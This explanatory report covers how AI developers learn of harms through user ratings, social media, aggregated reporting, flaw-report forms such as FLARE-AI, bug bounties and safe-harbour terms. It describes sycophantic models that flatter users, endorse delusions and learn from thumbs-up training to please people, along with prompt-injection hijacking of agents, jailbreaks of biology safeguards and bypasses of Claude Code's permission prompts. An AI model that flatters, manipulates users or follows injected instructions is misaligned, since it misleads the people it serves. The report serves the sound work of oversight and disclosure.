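To see how users felt about such conversations, Sharma and colleagues analyzed a separate set of about 564,000 conversations that users had rated between October 2024 and November 2025. Overall, 79.8% of the ratings were thumbs-up. For all three kinds of risk, the share was higher in conversations with moderate or severe potential, though the paper shows the exact rates for these conversations only in a chart.

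Users gave ratings well below average in conversations with signs that they had already acted against their own values or adopted a moral judgement that was not theirs, and they often expressed regret. But users who showed signs of having adopted a false belief gave more thumbs-up than average, presumably because they did not know it was false. A developer that relied on complaints would therefore hear less from users who had not noticed their mistakes.

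### Limits of the ratings evidence

Each rating covers a whole conversation, so a user may have liked a part unrelated to the risk. Sharma and colleagues had no comparison response, so they could not tell whether the same user would have rated a more careful answer even higher. People who rate conversations may differ from those who don't, and Claude's users may differ from those of other chatbots.

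Timing may explain part of the result. The share of ratings that were thumbs-up rose from 75.7% in October 2024 to 83.7% a year later, and risky conversations also became more common among the rated ones. Risky conversations would therefore tend to come from months with better ratings, which could account for a gap of up to about four percentage points even if users had no preference for them. The researchers found that the pattern held across topics, but they do not describe a similar check across months.

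The classifications are also approximate. More than 95% of Opus 4.5's ratings were within one level of a human's, but on a four-level scale that still allows considerable disagreement. "Potential" means that a conversation could plausibly mislead someone, whether or not it did. In 0.048% of the December conversations, the researchers found signs that a user had adopted a false belief. They consider this a minimum, because people may act on bad advice without telling Claude afterward.

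Some users may have been right to like the responses they got. In a related experiment with invented conversations, an overwhelmed person who had not eaten asked the AI to decide what they should do. The grading model classed a firm instruction to stop working and eat as disempowering, but rated favorably a response that gave similar advice and left the decision to the user. Many people would prefer the firm instruction and be no worse off. The case for calling a response harmful is much stronger in the severe conversations, in which Claude endorsed delusions.

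### A hypothetical million conversations

At the study's rate of 0.076%, 760 in one million conversations have severe potential to distort the user's beliefs. Suppose users rate 1% of all conversations and 20% of the ratings are negative (both figures are invented). The developer then receives 10,000 ratings, including 2,000 thumbs-down.

If users treat the 760 conversations like any others, they rate 1% of them and give a thumbs-down to 20% of those they rate. That makes 7.6 ratings, of which about six are thumbs-up and about 1.5 are thumbs-down (760 × 0.01 × 0.2). If users approve of these conversations more often than usual, they complain about even fewer.

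| Approval among the 760 conversations | Expected thumbs-down | Chance of no thumbs-down at all |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1.5 | 22% |
| 90% | 0.8 | 47% |
| 95% | 0.4 | 68% |

At 80% approval, staff who read all 2,000 thumbs-down conversations would find about as many severe cases as in 2,000 conversations chosen at random. At 90% approval, they would find half as many, so reading a random sample would be better for finding this kind of harm.

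A larger service, with 100 million conversations and 80% approval, would receive about 150 thumbs-down from severe cases, which is plenty to learn from. But they would be scattered among 200,000 thumbs-down, so the developer would need a way to find them.

### How often people give feedback

The assumption that users rate 1% of conversations is plausible but uncertain. According to *Reading Between the Lines* (2025), 372 people who used Cider Chat, a chatbot for software developers, rated about 2% of their conversations and 0.6% of individual exchanges over nine weeks.

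*Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (2023) reports that users of BlenderBot 3, a research chatbot Meta released in 2022, rated something in 19% of conversations. These users had agreed to share their data for research, so they may have been unusually willing to help. In the hypothetical example, a 19% rate would produce about 29 thumbs-down from the severe conversations out of 38,000 in total, so the proportion would be the same.

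BlenderBot's users gave a thumbs-down to 2.2% of its messages, but only 0.1% of all messages got one for being inappropriate. Most of the other thumbs-downs were for replies that made no sense or were off topic.

Not knowing about the feedback buttons explains only some of the missing feedback. *Constraining Participation* (2024) reports a survey of 526 users, 400 of whom said they had rated a response at some point. Of the 78 who gave reasons for never giving feedback, 27 had not known that they could. Most respondents had used the buttons at least once, so the low rates elsewhere may have more to do with how seldom people use them.

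A lack of replies may also discourage people. Of the 400 people who rated a response, 152 also wrote comments. Only 17 people answered a later question about how satisfied they were with the company's follow-up, which suggests that about one in nine commenters received a reply.

People complain much more often in the conversation itself. *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful* (2024) found feedback in the user's own words in 454 of 1,000 longer conversations from one public collection and 485 of 1,000 from another. For example, a user might tell the chatbot that it has misunderstood without using a rating button. Developers could use software to collect these comments, though most probably concern ordinary mistakes. This would include users who do not bother to send a report, but it would still miss problems that users do not notice.

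### How reliable the feedback is

*BlenderBot 3* (2022) reports that when Meta asked crowdworkers to check users' ratings of the chatbot, they agreed with 70% of the thumbs-up and 79% of the thumbs-down. A crowdworker may not know what the user was trying to do, so a disagreement doesn't necessarily mean the user was wrong. Still, a developer that treated every thumbs-down as a failure would often act on a disputed judgement.

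Refusals cause a more serious problem, because a person who asks for something dangerous may dislike a response that correctly withholds it. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used reactions from users of Meta's AI chatbot to train a scoring model to predict whether a user would react to a response with a heart, which happened to about 0.1% of messages. The model sometimes gave low scores to valid refusals, and filtering the training data helped only slightly.

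Ratings can therefore mislead a developer, because users give a thumbs-up to some dangerous responses and a thumbs-down to some correct refusals.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI learned that users' approval can be misleading when it updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, on 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version flattered users and agreed with them too readily, a fault called sycophancy. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

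The way OpenAI trained the update was part of the cause. During this stage of training, the model writes responses, and OpenAI scores them using several "reward signals", such as whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe. The model then becomes more likely to write responses that score well. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users.

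Suppose a user describes a plan to leave a secure job and put their savings into a risky business. A response that calls the plan brilliant may get more thumbs-up than one that lists its problems. If this happens in thousands of conversations, a model trained on those ratings learns to praise people's plans.

OpenAI's early assessment was that the new signal and other changes, which had each looked beneficial separately, together weakened the main signal that had been keeping sycophancy in check. The company did not say how much of the problem came from the ratings. In its first, shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

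OpenAI released the update after its automated tests generally gave good results, but none of the tests it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. The safety tests that could block a release mostly covered harm by malicious users, but this model could harm people who asked for ordinary advice. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off.

OpenAI also gave the new version to a small number of users and compared their ratings and usage with those of people on the old one. The users seemed to like it, and OpenAI released it despite the testers' doubts. This trial was a poor check on the training because both relied on immediate approval, so a model that had learned to please people was likely to do well.

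For two days after the release, OpenAI monitored usage, internal signals and user feedback. By Sunday it had concluded that something was wrong. It changed the system prompt that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

*Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2025) emphasises the role of public complaints. People posted examples on social media in which ChatGPT had encouraged users to stop taking their medication or endorsed conspiracy theories. These posts helped reveal a problem that another form of user feedback, the thumbs-up, had helped cause. They were more useful because they showed what the model had said and why it was dangerous, while a thumbs-up showed only that someone had liked the response.

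OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy to its release process and treat faults in a model's behaviour as reasons to block a release, even if the only evidence was testers' judgement. It also planned to let volunteers try some models early, give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction and explain the known limitations of smaller updates. Most of these promises concerned testing before release, and neither account described a new way for users to report harm after release.

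Han and colleagues measured a similar trade-off at Meta. They trained three versions of a model, varying only the weight given to predicted heart reactions, and tested them on real users. The version with the most weight received 28% more hearts than the one with none, but scored lower for helpfulness and safety. Some models learned to end conversations with phrases such as "Bye! Sending Love!" A smaller weight raised hearts by 9.7% with little loss of helpfulness, although safety fell by a similar amount.

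Training on human preferences does not always make a model more sycophantic. Sharma and colleagues tested a scoring model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless responses. Choosing the responses it scored highest barely changed the rate of disempowering ones. That is better than raw ratings would suggest, but this scoring model would not have fixed the problem.

### What users know that developers don't

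The strongest case for user reports is that people use chatbots in situations that developers did not think to test. A nurse may notice that a model confuses two drugs with similar names in her country. A teenager may recognise an innocent-looking phrase as current slang for self-harm that a developer's staff and filters would miss. Each has the knowledge to identify the problem from a single response.

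Dai and colleagues cite research on "everyday algorithm auditing", in which ordinary users post examples of a system's faults and others check whether they see the same faults. Users bring knowledge of their own culture and work. During the GPT-4o episode, for example, some people noticed that the model had become worse at quantitative tasks they knew well.

Reports can be especially valuable in languages that a developer tests less thoroughly. In 2020 and 2021, the non-profit Mozilla used a browser extension to collect reports of recommended YouTube videos that people regretted watching. It found that people who did not speak English were the most seriously affected. A developer could also discover such a difference by testing in more languages, but reports would help it decide which to test first.

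Users can also say what happened after they closed the chat. A transcript may show that a model recommended a dangerous dose, but not whether anyone took it. If a user reports that a relative followed the advice and went to hospital, the developer learns about an actual injury. Staff may struggle to confirm the story, and one case can't show how common the problem is, but no test before release could have revealed the injury.

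Social media is an unreliable substitute for a reporting system. Dai and colleagues point out that sycophancy was easy to turn into a funny or alarming post and affected users of all kinds. A fault that affects a few hundred speakers of one language may never attract attention. Around the same time, people on Reddit described relatives who developed "spiritual delusions" while using ChatGPT, but these stories did not lead to as decisive a public response. That problem was probably also harder to fix, since some cases had begun before the April update and restoring the old model would not have solved them.

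### False and coordinated reports

Some people will misuse any reporting system that can change what others see. Dai and colleagues describe "review bombing", in which a crowd posts hostile reviews to damage a product, as a serious concern for reports about AI. Supporters of a politician could similarly flag every critical answer about that person as harmful.

On social media, a false report might get an opponent's post removed or their account suspended. A false report about a private chat can't do that, but it could still do damage if the developer trained its model on reports or tightened a filter in response.

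Unlike sites that publish reviews, developers can require each report to include the conversation and then check what the model said. That would expose an invented quotation, but not a real answer reported in bad faith. Staff still have to decide whether the answer was harmful, and 500 reports from an organised group should not count for more than one well-explained report from someone else.

Honest reports can also give a distorted picture. Studies of other reporting systems show that groups differ in how often they report various kinds of problems. If young men report 5% of the harmful responses they receive and older women report 1%, equal numbers of reports from the two groups would mean the women had received five times as many harmful responses. Statisticians can try to correct for this, but they need independent evidence of how often each group reports.

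### Turning single reports into a pattern

Dai and colleagues propose using reports more systematically, in an approach they call aggregated individual reporting. People who use or are affected by a particular system report specific bad experiences. An administrator continually combines the reports to look for faults in the system, and acts on any it finds. The administrator could be the developer, an outside body, or an organisation that uses the system, such as a hospital.

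One model for the proposal is the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System in the United States. Reports identify the vaccine, the batch, the suspected side effect and the patient's demographic details. A single report doesn't show that a vaccine caused an illness, because the patient might have fallen ill anyway. Officials look for side effects that people report more often than expected, then investigate. Aviation has a similar system for safety problems, and experts there have long accepted that reports reveal dangers that might otherwise go unnoticed.

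A developer could apply the same method to a chatbot. Suppose it normally receives five reports a week that the chatbot told someone to stop taking prescribed medication, then receives 14 in the week after an update. If nothing had changed, the chance of getting 14 or more would be about 0.07%, assuming the reports are independent. No single report would justify withdrawing the update, but 14 together would be a good reason to investigate it urgently.

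This calculation depends on how many reports the developer should expect. If a news story about chatbots and medication had made people twice as likely to report, the expected number would be ten. The chance of 14 or more would then rise to about 14%, so the increase would no longer be surprising.

Checking many categories also creates false alarms. A developer that monitored 500 similar categories each week would expect a result this unusual about once every three weeks by chance. It could require stronger evidence before acting, but would then take longer to notice a real problem. In related work on loan decisions, Dai's team used a test that limits the overall risk of a false alarm even though the administrator checks the data repeatedly.

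The details people include in reports determine which patterns an administrator can find. Early in the COVID-19 vaccine rollout, doctors noticed cases of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart. Later analysis of the reports helped show that the increased risk was concentrated in younger men. Dai and colleagues argue that officials could have confirmed this sooner if they had compared demographic groups from the start. For a chatbot, useful details might include the language, the model version and the length of the conversation, none of which would require the user's name.

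Even when every complaint gets a response, patterns across complaints may go unnoticed. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau forwards complaints to banks and requires them to respond, but according to Dai and colleagues, it does not analyse the complaints itself. Academic researchers found worrying trends in the same data. Detailed flaw reports from experts have a similar limitation if a company fixes each fault separately without checking what the faults have in common.

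The usefulness of a reporting system depends heavily on who runs it. A developer knows how many conversations took place and when it changed the model, and it can reverse a bad update within a day or so. But it can also ignore the results or keep them secret. An outside body can publish them, but it usually knows only what people report, so it can't easily tell whether 14 reports are a lot. It may also run out of money, as several independent projects have.

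As of June 2025, Dai and colleagues knew of no such public system in mainstream use for AI. They argue for one mainly from experience in other fields. Vaccines are an easier case, because patients receive a known product in recorded doses and doctors can diagnose many of the side effects. A chatbot gives each user different responses, and people may disagree about whether one was harmful. User reports would probably work best for specific, recognisable dangers, such as advice to stop taking medication, and would do little to catch flattery that users enjoy.

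### Reports compared with automated detection

Classifiers can block a harmful response immediately, but they detect kinds of harm the developer has already defined. Privacy-preserving analysis groups and summarises large numbers of conversations, so staff can look for patterns without reading each one. Sharma and colleagues used Anthropic's tool for this, which was called Clio and is now called Anthropic Insights.

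| | User reports | Classifiers | Analysis of many conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm that the user wanted | Rarely found | Can be found | Can be found |
| Harm that the user did not notice | Rarely found | Found if the developer has defined it | Can be found |
| An unfamiliar kind of harm | Found if a user recognises it | Often missed | Found if it forms a visible pattern |
| Harm after the conversation | Found if someone reports it | Missed | Found only if the user mentions it later |
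| How common the harm is | Poor evidence | Better evidence, after correcting for errors | Better evidence, after correcting for errors |

Automated detection can catch much of the harm that users don't report. In the hypothetical million conversations, users would give a thumbs-down to 1.5 of the 760 severe cases, or 0.2%. Sharma and colleagues' first filter kept almost 90% of the moderate or severe conversations in a validation set. If it did equally well on the 760 severe cases, about 680 would reach the next stage.

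When a harm is rare, even an accurate classifier can flag more harmless conversations than harmful ones. If a classifier caught those 680 conversations but also wrongly flagged one in every 1,000 of the rest, it would produce about 1,000 false alarms. Staff could review 1,680 conversations much more easily than a million, but a developer that acted on each flag automatically would make many mistakes.

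Automated methods also depend on what the developer thinks to look for and how much of a conversation they examine. Anthropic acknowledges that its safeguards mainly check individual exchanges and may miss harm that builds up over time. For example, a chatbot might gradually encourage a delusion over 50 messages, none of which looks alarming on its own. Sharma and colleagues examined whole conversations but could not follow a user from one conversation to the next.

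The company that holds the conversations largely controls who can study them. In a pilot programme, Anthropic let three outside research institutions design and run their own studies using its Anthropic Insights tool. Anthropic reviewed their drafts for accuracy and asked them to correct some descriptions of the tool, but says the findings and conclusions were the researchers' own. It also published the data the tool gave them. The arrangement lets outsiders choose some of the questions, but they still have to use the company's software.

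User reports and automated analysis work better together. Suppose three teenagers report that a chatbot gave dangerous advice after they used a new slang term for self-harm. Staff could search for the term and find 400 similar conversations that nobody had reported. The search would show how common the problem was, but staff would not have known which term to search for without the reports.

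## Reports from outside researchers

A user who reports a dangerous answer usually leaves the developer to work out what caused it and whether it will happen again. A researcher can do much of that work before contacting the developer. The resulting flaw report describes the failure in enough detail for the developer to reproduce it.

### What a flaw report contains

Suppose a researcher finds that an AI agent sometimes follows instructions hidden in a web page. A thumbs-down would give the developer one conversation in which this happened. A flaw report would also include the model version, how the researcher accessed it, the steps that trigger the failure and how often they work.

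How a researcher accessed the model matters because safeguards and system prompts differ between products. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found in *FLARE-AI* that most reporting systems ask only for the model's name or leave the other details to an open text box.

Language models fail less predictably than ordinary software. Cattell and Ghosh (2024) argue that reports of these failures therefore have to meet a standard of statistical validity. Stanford CRFM's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025) recommends that reporters state how often the undesirable response appears for relevant prompts.

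The developer's staff can use that figure to decide how many times to try to reproduce the failure. If a failure occurs in 5% of independent attempts, someone who tries 20 times has a 36% chance of never seeing it, and might dismiss a correct report. They would need 59 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

How often an attack works can also decide whether a researcher gets paid. In its safety bug bounty, a programme that rewards outsiders for finding flaws, OpenAI (2026) accepts reports of hijacked agents only if the attack works at least 50% of the time. An attack that works 40% of the time has a 37% chance of succeeding at least five times in ten attempts, but only about a 3% chance of succeeding at least 50 times in 100. A researcher who stops after ten attempts may therefore submit a flaw that OpenAI rejects.

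Longpre and colleagues include a sample report about a researcher who extracted confidential details of OpenAI's models through its API. The reporter rates the severity as high and plans to publish within 30 days. The report lists GPT-3.5-Turbo as the affected system but describes results for two other models, ada and babbage, so OpenAI's staff would have to ask which models they needed to fix.

### Where researchers can send a report

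The table compares the main channels at three developers. The entries on publication for OpenAI and Google come from Longpre and colleagues' survey.

| Channel | What it is for | Reward | May the reporter publish? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's safety email | Safety issues and jailbreaks that staff can replicate | None mentioned | No terms stated |
| Anthropic's universal jailbreak form | Techniques that defeat safeguards across many requests about biological threats | None mentioned | No terms stated |
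| Anthropic's bug bounty | Security flaws in its infrastructure and code | Yes | After written confirmation from Anthropic |
| Anthropic's model safety bounty | Universal jailbreaks concerning biological threats | Up to $35,000 | Only with Anthropic's permission |
| OpenAI's report form | Content that breaks its rules | None mentioned | No route to publication |
| OpenAI's safety bounty | Hijacked agents, other harmful actions by agents, leaks of OpenAI's confidential information, and ways around account controls | Up to $7,500 | Route available through Bugcrowd |
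| Google's AI vulnerability programme | Security flaws and abuse, such as unauthorised actions and data theft | Up to $30,000 | Route available |

Someone reporting a jailbreak to Anthropic could easily choose the wrong channel. Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* excludes red-teaming of its models and problems with their responses, and refers people to a user safety email address. The May 2026 rules for Anthropic's bug bounty on the platform HackerOne exclude the same subjects but give a different address. In July, Anthropic listed only the user safety address on its Transparency Hub, so that may be the better choice, or a researcher could write to both.

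Anthropic closed an older, unpaid programme for security reports in May and directed researchers to the bug bounty. The bounty pays only the first person to report a flaw, and it pays a single reward for several flaws with the same cause.

Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) is open only to accepted applicants, who receive a set of harmful biological questions and free access to a version of Anthropic's most advanced model with its live filters. Anthropic offered rewards of up to $15,000 in 2024 and later raised the maximum to $25,000 in *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*. People outside the programme can report vulnerabilities through the form in Anthropic's *Public Vulnerability Reporting*.

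OpenAI launched its safety bounty in March 2026. According to SecurityWeek, it runs on the platform Bugcrowd under the same rules as the company's security bounty, with some additions. Briefly's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks* says the maximum reward of $7,500 is for serious, consistently reproducible flaws, and that the report must recommend a fix.

The programme excludes jailbreaks, but OpenAI sometimes runs separate campaigns for them. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) offered $25,000 to the first accepted participant to defeat the safeguards on all five of its biology questions with a single prompt.

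Google pays up to $20,000 for a report of a flaw that lets someone make one of its main AI products take unauthorised actions, and bonuses can raise the total to $30,000, according to Expert Insights' *Google Launches AI Vulnerability Reward Program With Payouts Up To $30,000*. Reports of flaws that allow theft of sensitive data earn $15,000, and those that allow model theft earn up to $5,000. Google had paid more than $430,000 for reports of flaws in its AI products before it opened this reward programme.

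Sources disagree about what Google's programme covers. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* reports that it excludes jailbreaks and prompt injections (hidden instructions). Longpre and colleagues found that Google divides prompt attacks into four categories and accepts three. Google may be classifying attacks by their results, so that a prompt injection counts if it leads to data theft. TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties* reports that Google's managers acknowledged that the scope of its earlier AI rewards "wasn't always clear".

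### Why developers limit scope and publication

Developers exclude most jailbreaks from general bounties partly because they are hard to price. Google's *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* explains that a jailbreak typically affects only the user's own session, so its impact on other users is hard to assess. Google also rewards the first person to report a flaw, and it struggles to decide when two jailbreaks are the same.

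Duplicate reports are a problem because someone could change a few words in a known prompt and claim another reward. Security researchers told Longpre and colleagues that near-identical reports could flood a system, and suggested using software that compares reports by meaning.

Google's point about impact is weaker for the most dangerous information. If a jailbreak helped someone make a biological weapon, the victims would be people other than the user. Anthropic and OpenAI acknowledge this danger by paying for universal jailbreaks in biology. Limiting the rewards to a set list of questions makes the results easier to compare.

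OpenAI also excludes jailbreaks that only make a model rude or get it to produce information anyone could find with a search engine. It considers paying for flaws outside its listed categories if they lead directly to user harm and have a specific fix. The sycophancy in GPT-4o might not have qualified, because OpenAI had to withdraw the whole update to correct it.

Restricting when researchers can publish a flaw protects users while the company fixes it. Anthropic says it supports researchers' right to publish security flaws and wants only to coordinate the timing. But it asks them to wait for its written confirmation, and its own rules set no date after which they may publish without it. A company that is slow to confirm could therefore delay a warning that customers need.

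The model safety bounty has stricter rules. Participants sign a non-disclosure agreement and may not reveal a jailbreak outside the programme without Anthropic's consent, even after the company has fixed it. Secrecy is easy to justify for the harmful questions, but harder to justify for fixed flaws that other researchers could study.

The agreement could also delay warnings to other developers. A participant in the model safety bounty who found that a technique also worked on another company's model would seem to need Anthropic's permission to share it. In its rules for security flaws, by contrast, Anthropic promises never to stop researchers from reporting similar problems elsewhere.

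### Twelve ways to report a flaw

Longpre and colleagues surveyed 12 reporting systems run by AI developers, security organisations and public databases of AI failures. Between June and August 2025 they also consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations. Fourteen of the experts were academics, the largest group, and nine worked for AI developers. Most of the organisations were in North America or Europe.

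Many of the AI researchers the team interviewed did not know about existing reporting channels, particularly OpenAI's and Anthropic's. Only three of the 12 reporting systems allowed anonymous reports: Anthropic's HackerOne form, the AI Incident Database and the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), a security group at Carnegie Mellon University. Nine had a route to public disclosure, and eight had a process for sharing reports with other affected organisations. The team examined Anthropic's form in July 2025, before the company reorganised its HackerOne programmes, so the details about that form may be out of date.

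The systems' forms had between seven fields, on OpenAI's Bugcrowd form, and 53, on the form from MITRE, a non-profit that catalogues attacks on AI systems. Longer forms did not always gather more useful information. OpenAI's own report form had 12 to 15 fields but covered eight of the kinds of information in the comparison, while its seven-field Bugcrowd form covered 11.

Organisations that receive reports said they need to know whether a flaw is already public, because attackers may be about to use it, but only Google and CERT/CC asked for this information.

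Flaws that affect several companies take the most work to report. Anthropic asks researchers to send a separate report to each affected organisation. *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026) estimates that notifying a dozen organisations could take a day or more. If the researcher tells only one developer, the others may never learn of the flaw, because the survey found little evidence that AI companies share such reports with competitors.

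Anthropic and other developers exchange some information about risks through an industry group, the Frontier Model Forum. In 2026 the forum announced plans to include a broader range of organisations outside its membership. This could spread warnings faster, but a researcher would still depend on the company that first received the report to pass it on.

### FLARE-AI, from classification to routing

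Longpre's team built FLARE-AI (Flaw Reporting for AI) so that a researcher can write one report and send it to everyone affected. The form has eight steps and begins with three yes-or-no questions:

- Has the flaw already caused harm?
- Could someone with bad intent use it?
- Does it involve real or synthetic child sexual abuse material?

A researcher who found in a test that the agent follows hidden instructions would answer no, yes and no. The form would then include questions about possible attackers. Someone reporting wrong medical advice that had already injured a patient would give different answers and see different questions.

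If someone answers yes to the third question, the form stops the report and directs them to specialised authorities, because possessing this material can be illegal even for someone who only wants to submit it as evidence.

In the second step, the researcher identifies the affected system and can give contact details. Later questions cover the flaw's effects, how to reproduce it and whether the researcher plans to publish. The form links to the developer's policies to help the researcher judge whether the behaviour breaks a rule.

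The researcher rates harm to individuals and harm to society separately. Academics had asked for separate ratings because a problem like sycophancy might look minor in one conversation but become serious across millions.

In the last step, the researcher can download the report or choose who should receive it, and the form suggests recipients based on the earlier answers. FLARE-AI produces a machine-readable file that each organisation's software can convert into its own format. FLARE-AI does not store reports by default, so a researcher can also use it to prepare a report and send it privately.

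Only part of this delivery system was working when the team released FLARE-AI on 1 July 2026. The release was a demonstration that sent reports to "a few organizations", which the team did not name. Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms* identifies CERT/CC as one recipient. CERT/CC's experts will review FLARE-AI reports and, if warranted, arrange disclosure with the affected companies. They can also add a flaw to the public catalogue that security teams use to track vulnerabilities.

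OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all advised on the design. Longpre and colleagues say that several of the organisations they worked with have committed to connecting to the system, but do not make clear whether these include any of the three. Advising on a form is a much smaller commitment than agreeing to process the reports submitted through it. Until the developers confirm they are connected, a researcher reporting an urgent flaw should also contact each one directly.

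### Short forms for reporters, details for developers

In the consultations, security researchers, who send reports, wanted a short form and warned that too many required questions would discourage people from reporting. But developers, who receive the reports, wanted enough detail to send each one to the right team, including the access route, a way to find the relevant session and the reporter's country, which can affect the developer's legal duties.

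FLARE-AI requires six answers and allows up to 30. It shows the optional questions only when relevant, and people who lack technical knowledge can choose "unknown" for some of them. Security researchers tried early versions by reporting real flaws they had found, and the team changed confusing terms in response.

This compromise lets a busy person submit a brief report and an expert give more detail. But if reporters usually answer only the six required questions, the developer's staff will have to write back for the information they need to repair the flaw, and they can't do that when the reporter is anonymous. Longpre and colleagues have not yet measured whether FLARE-AI increases the number of reports or helps companies sort them faster.

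The developer could reduce the conflict by filling in details it already has. A button in the product could attach the model version, system prompt and settings, with the user's permission. The researcher would then only have to explain what went wrong. This would not work for a flaw that affects several companies' products, because no single developer has all the records.

### Legal risks and safe harbour

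Looking for flaws can break a developer's terms of service. Bugcrowd quotes a warning that these terms may prohibit reverse engineering or automated data collection, which can deter people from looking. Anti-hacking laws are another risk.

According to CyberScoop, the US Department of Justice announced in 2022 that it would no longer seek criminal charges under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act for good-faith security research. Someone who tests a chatbot for racial bias may not know whether that counts as security research. The policy also doesn't stop companies from suing researchers.

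A safe harbour is a company's promise not to take legal action against people who test its systems in good faith. HackerOne's *Safe Harbor* provides two standard versions, one for conventional security research and a newer one for AI research, including tests of a model's behaviour and attempts to get past its safeguards. New programmes on HackerOne adopt the security version by default, but a company must opt in to the AI version.

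Anthropic's disclosure policy and bug bounty rules both offer a safe harbour for research that follows them, but both exclude tests of the model's responses. A researcher who emails Anthropic about a jailbreak therefore has no clear promise of protection, even though the company asks for such reports. HackerOne's May 2026 record of the bounty does not show that Anthropic has adopted the AI version of the safe harbour. Participants in the model safety bounty are better protected because Anthropic has authorised their tests.

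Anthropic also decides "in our sole determination" whether someone acted in good faith. HackerOne advises against this and recommends that the company and the researcher try to agree, then follow established best practice if they can't. It also recommends never withdrawing protection retroactively. These are sensible safeguards for a researcher whose findings might embarrass the company.

HackerOne, which sells services to security programmes, says that all the leading ones already provide some form of safe harbour. Its examples include General Motors and the US Postal Service but no AI developer.

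Even a strong safe harbour binds only the company that offers it, so a test that involves another firm's product may need that firm's permission too. Anthropic's version covers legal action but does not promise to keep a tester's account open, and an automated filter can easily mistake repeated attempts to get past safeguards for misuse.

### Reports and repairs in Claude Code

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can ask for permission before it runs a command on a user's computer. In its May 2026 bug bounty rules, Anthropic said it was working on a broader fix for the whole class of flaws that let commands bypass this request. It still welcomed reports of such flaws but warned that it would probably close a report as a duplicate if the fix would cover the flaw.

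The warning suggests that outside reports had helped reveal a shared weakness, which Anthropic chose to fix as a whole. The rules do not identify those reports or include a completion date for the fix, so this case shows a company responding to a recurring flaw but not whether the fix worked.

Anthropic's published rules also help researchers avoid wasted work. According to the rules, Claude Code has a mode in which it can change any file in the folder where it is running, and other software may then execute those files. Anthropic does not consider this a flaw, because the user has chosen the mode. Researchers who read the rules first may disagree, but they will know not to expect a reward for reporting it.

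Published test results could help in a similar way. Anthropic reported that hidden instructions hijacked Haiku 5.5 within 15 tries in 24.4% of screen-based tasks. If a researcher's own instructions succeeded in 80% of such tasks within the same number of tries, the researcher would have good reason to think the problem was worse than Anthropic had measured, though a proper comparison would require Anthropic's tasks and settings.

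An exercise at DEF CON, a large hacking conference, gave testers this kind of information in advance. Hundreds of participants received detailed model cards describing what the model was for and which failures counted. They submitted reports with statistical evidence, and an independent panel settled disputes. In Anthropic's bug bounty, by contrast, the company alone decides whether a reported vulnerability exists.

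Reports can also lead a developer to correct what it publishes. Anthropic may pay $100 for a report that leads it to describe a security risk in its documentation, even if it doesn't change the software.
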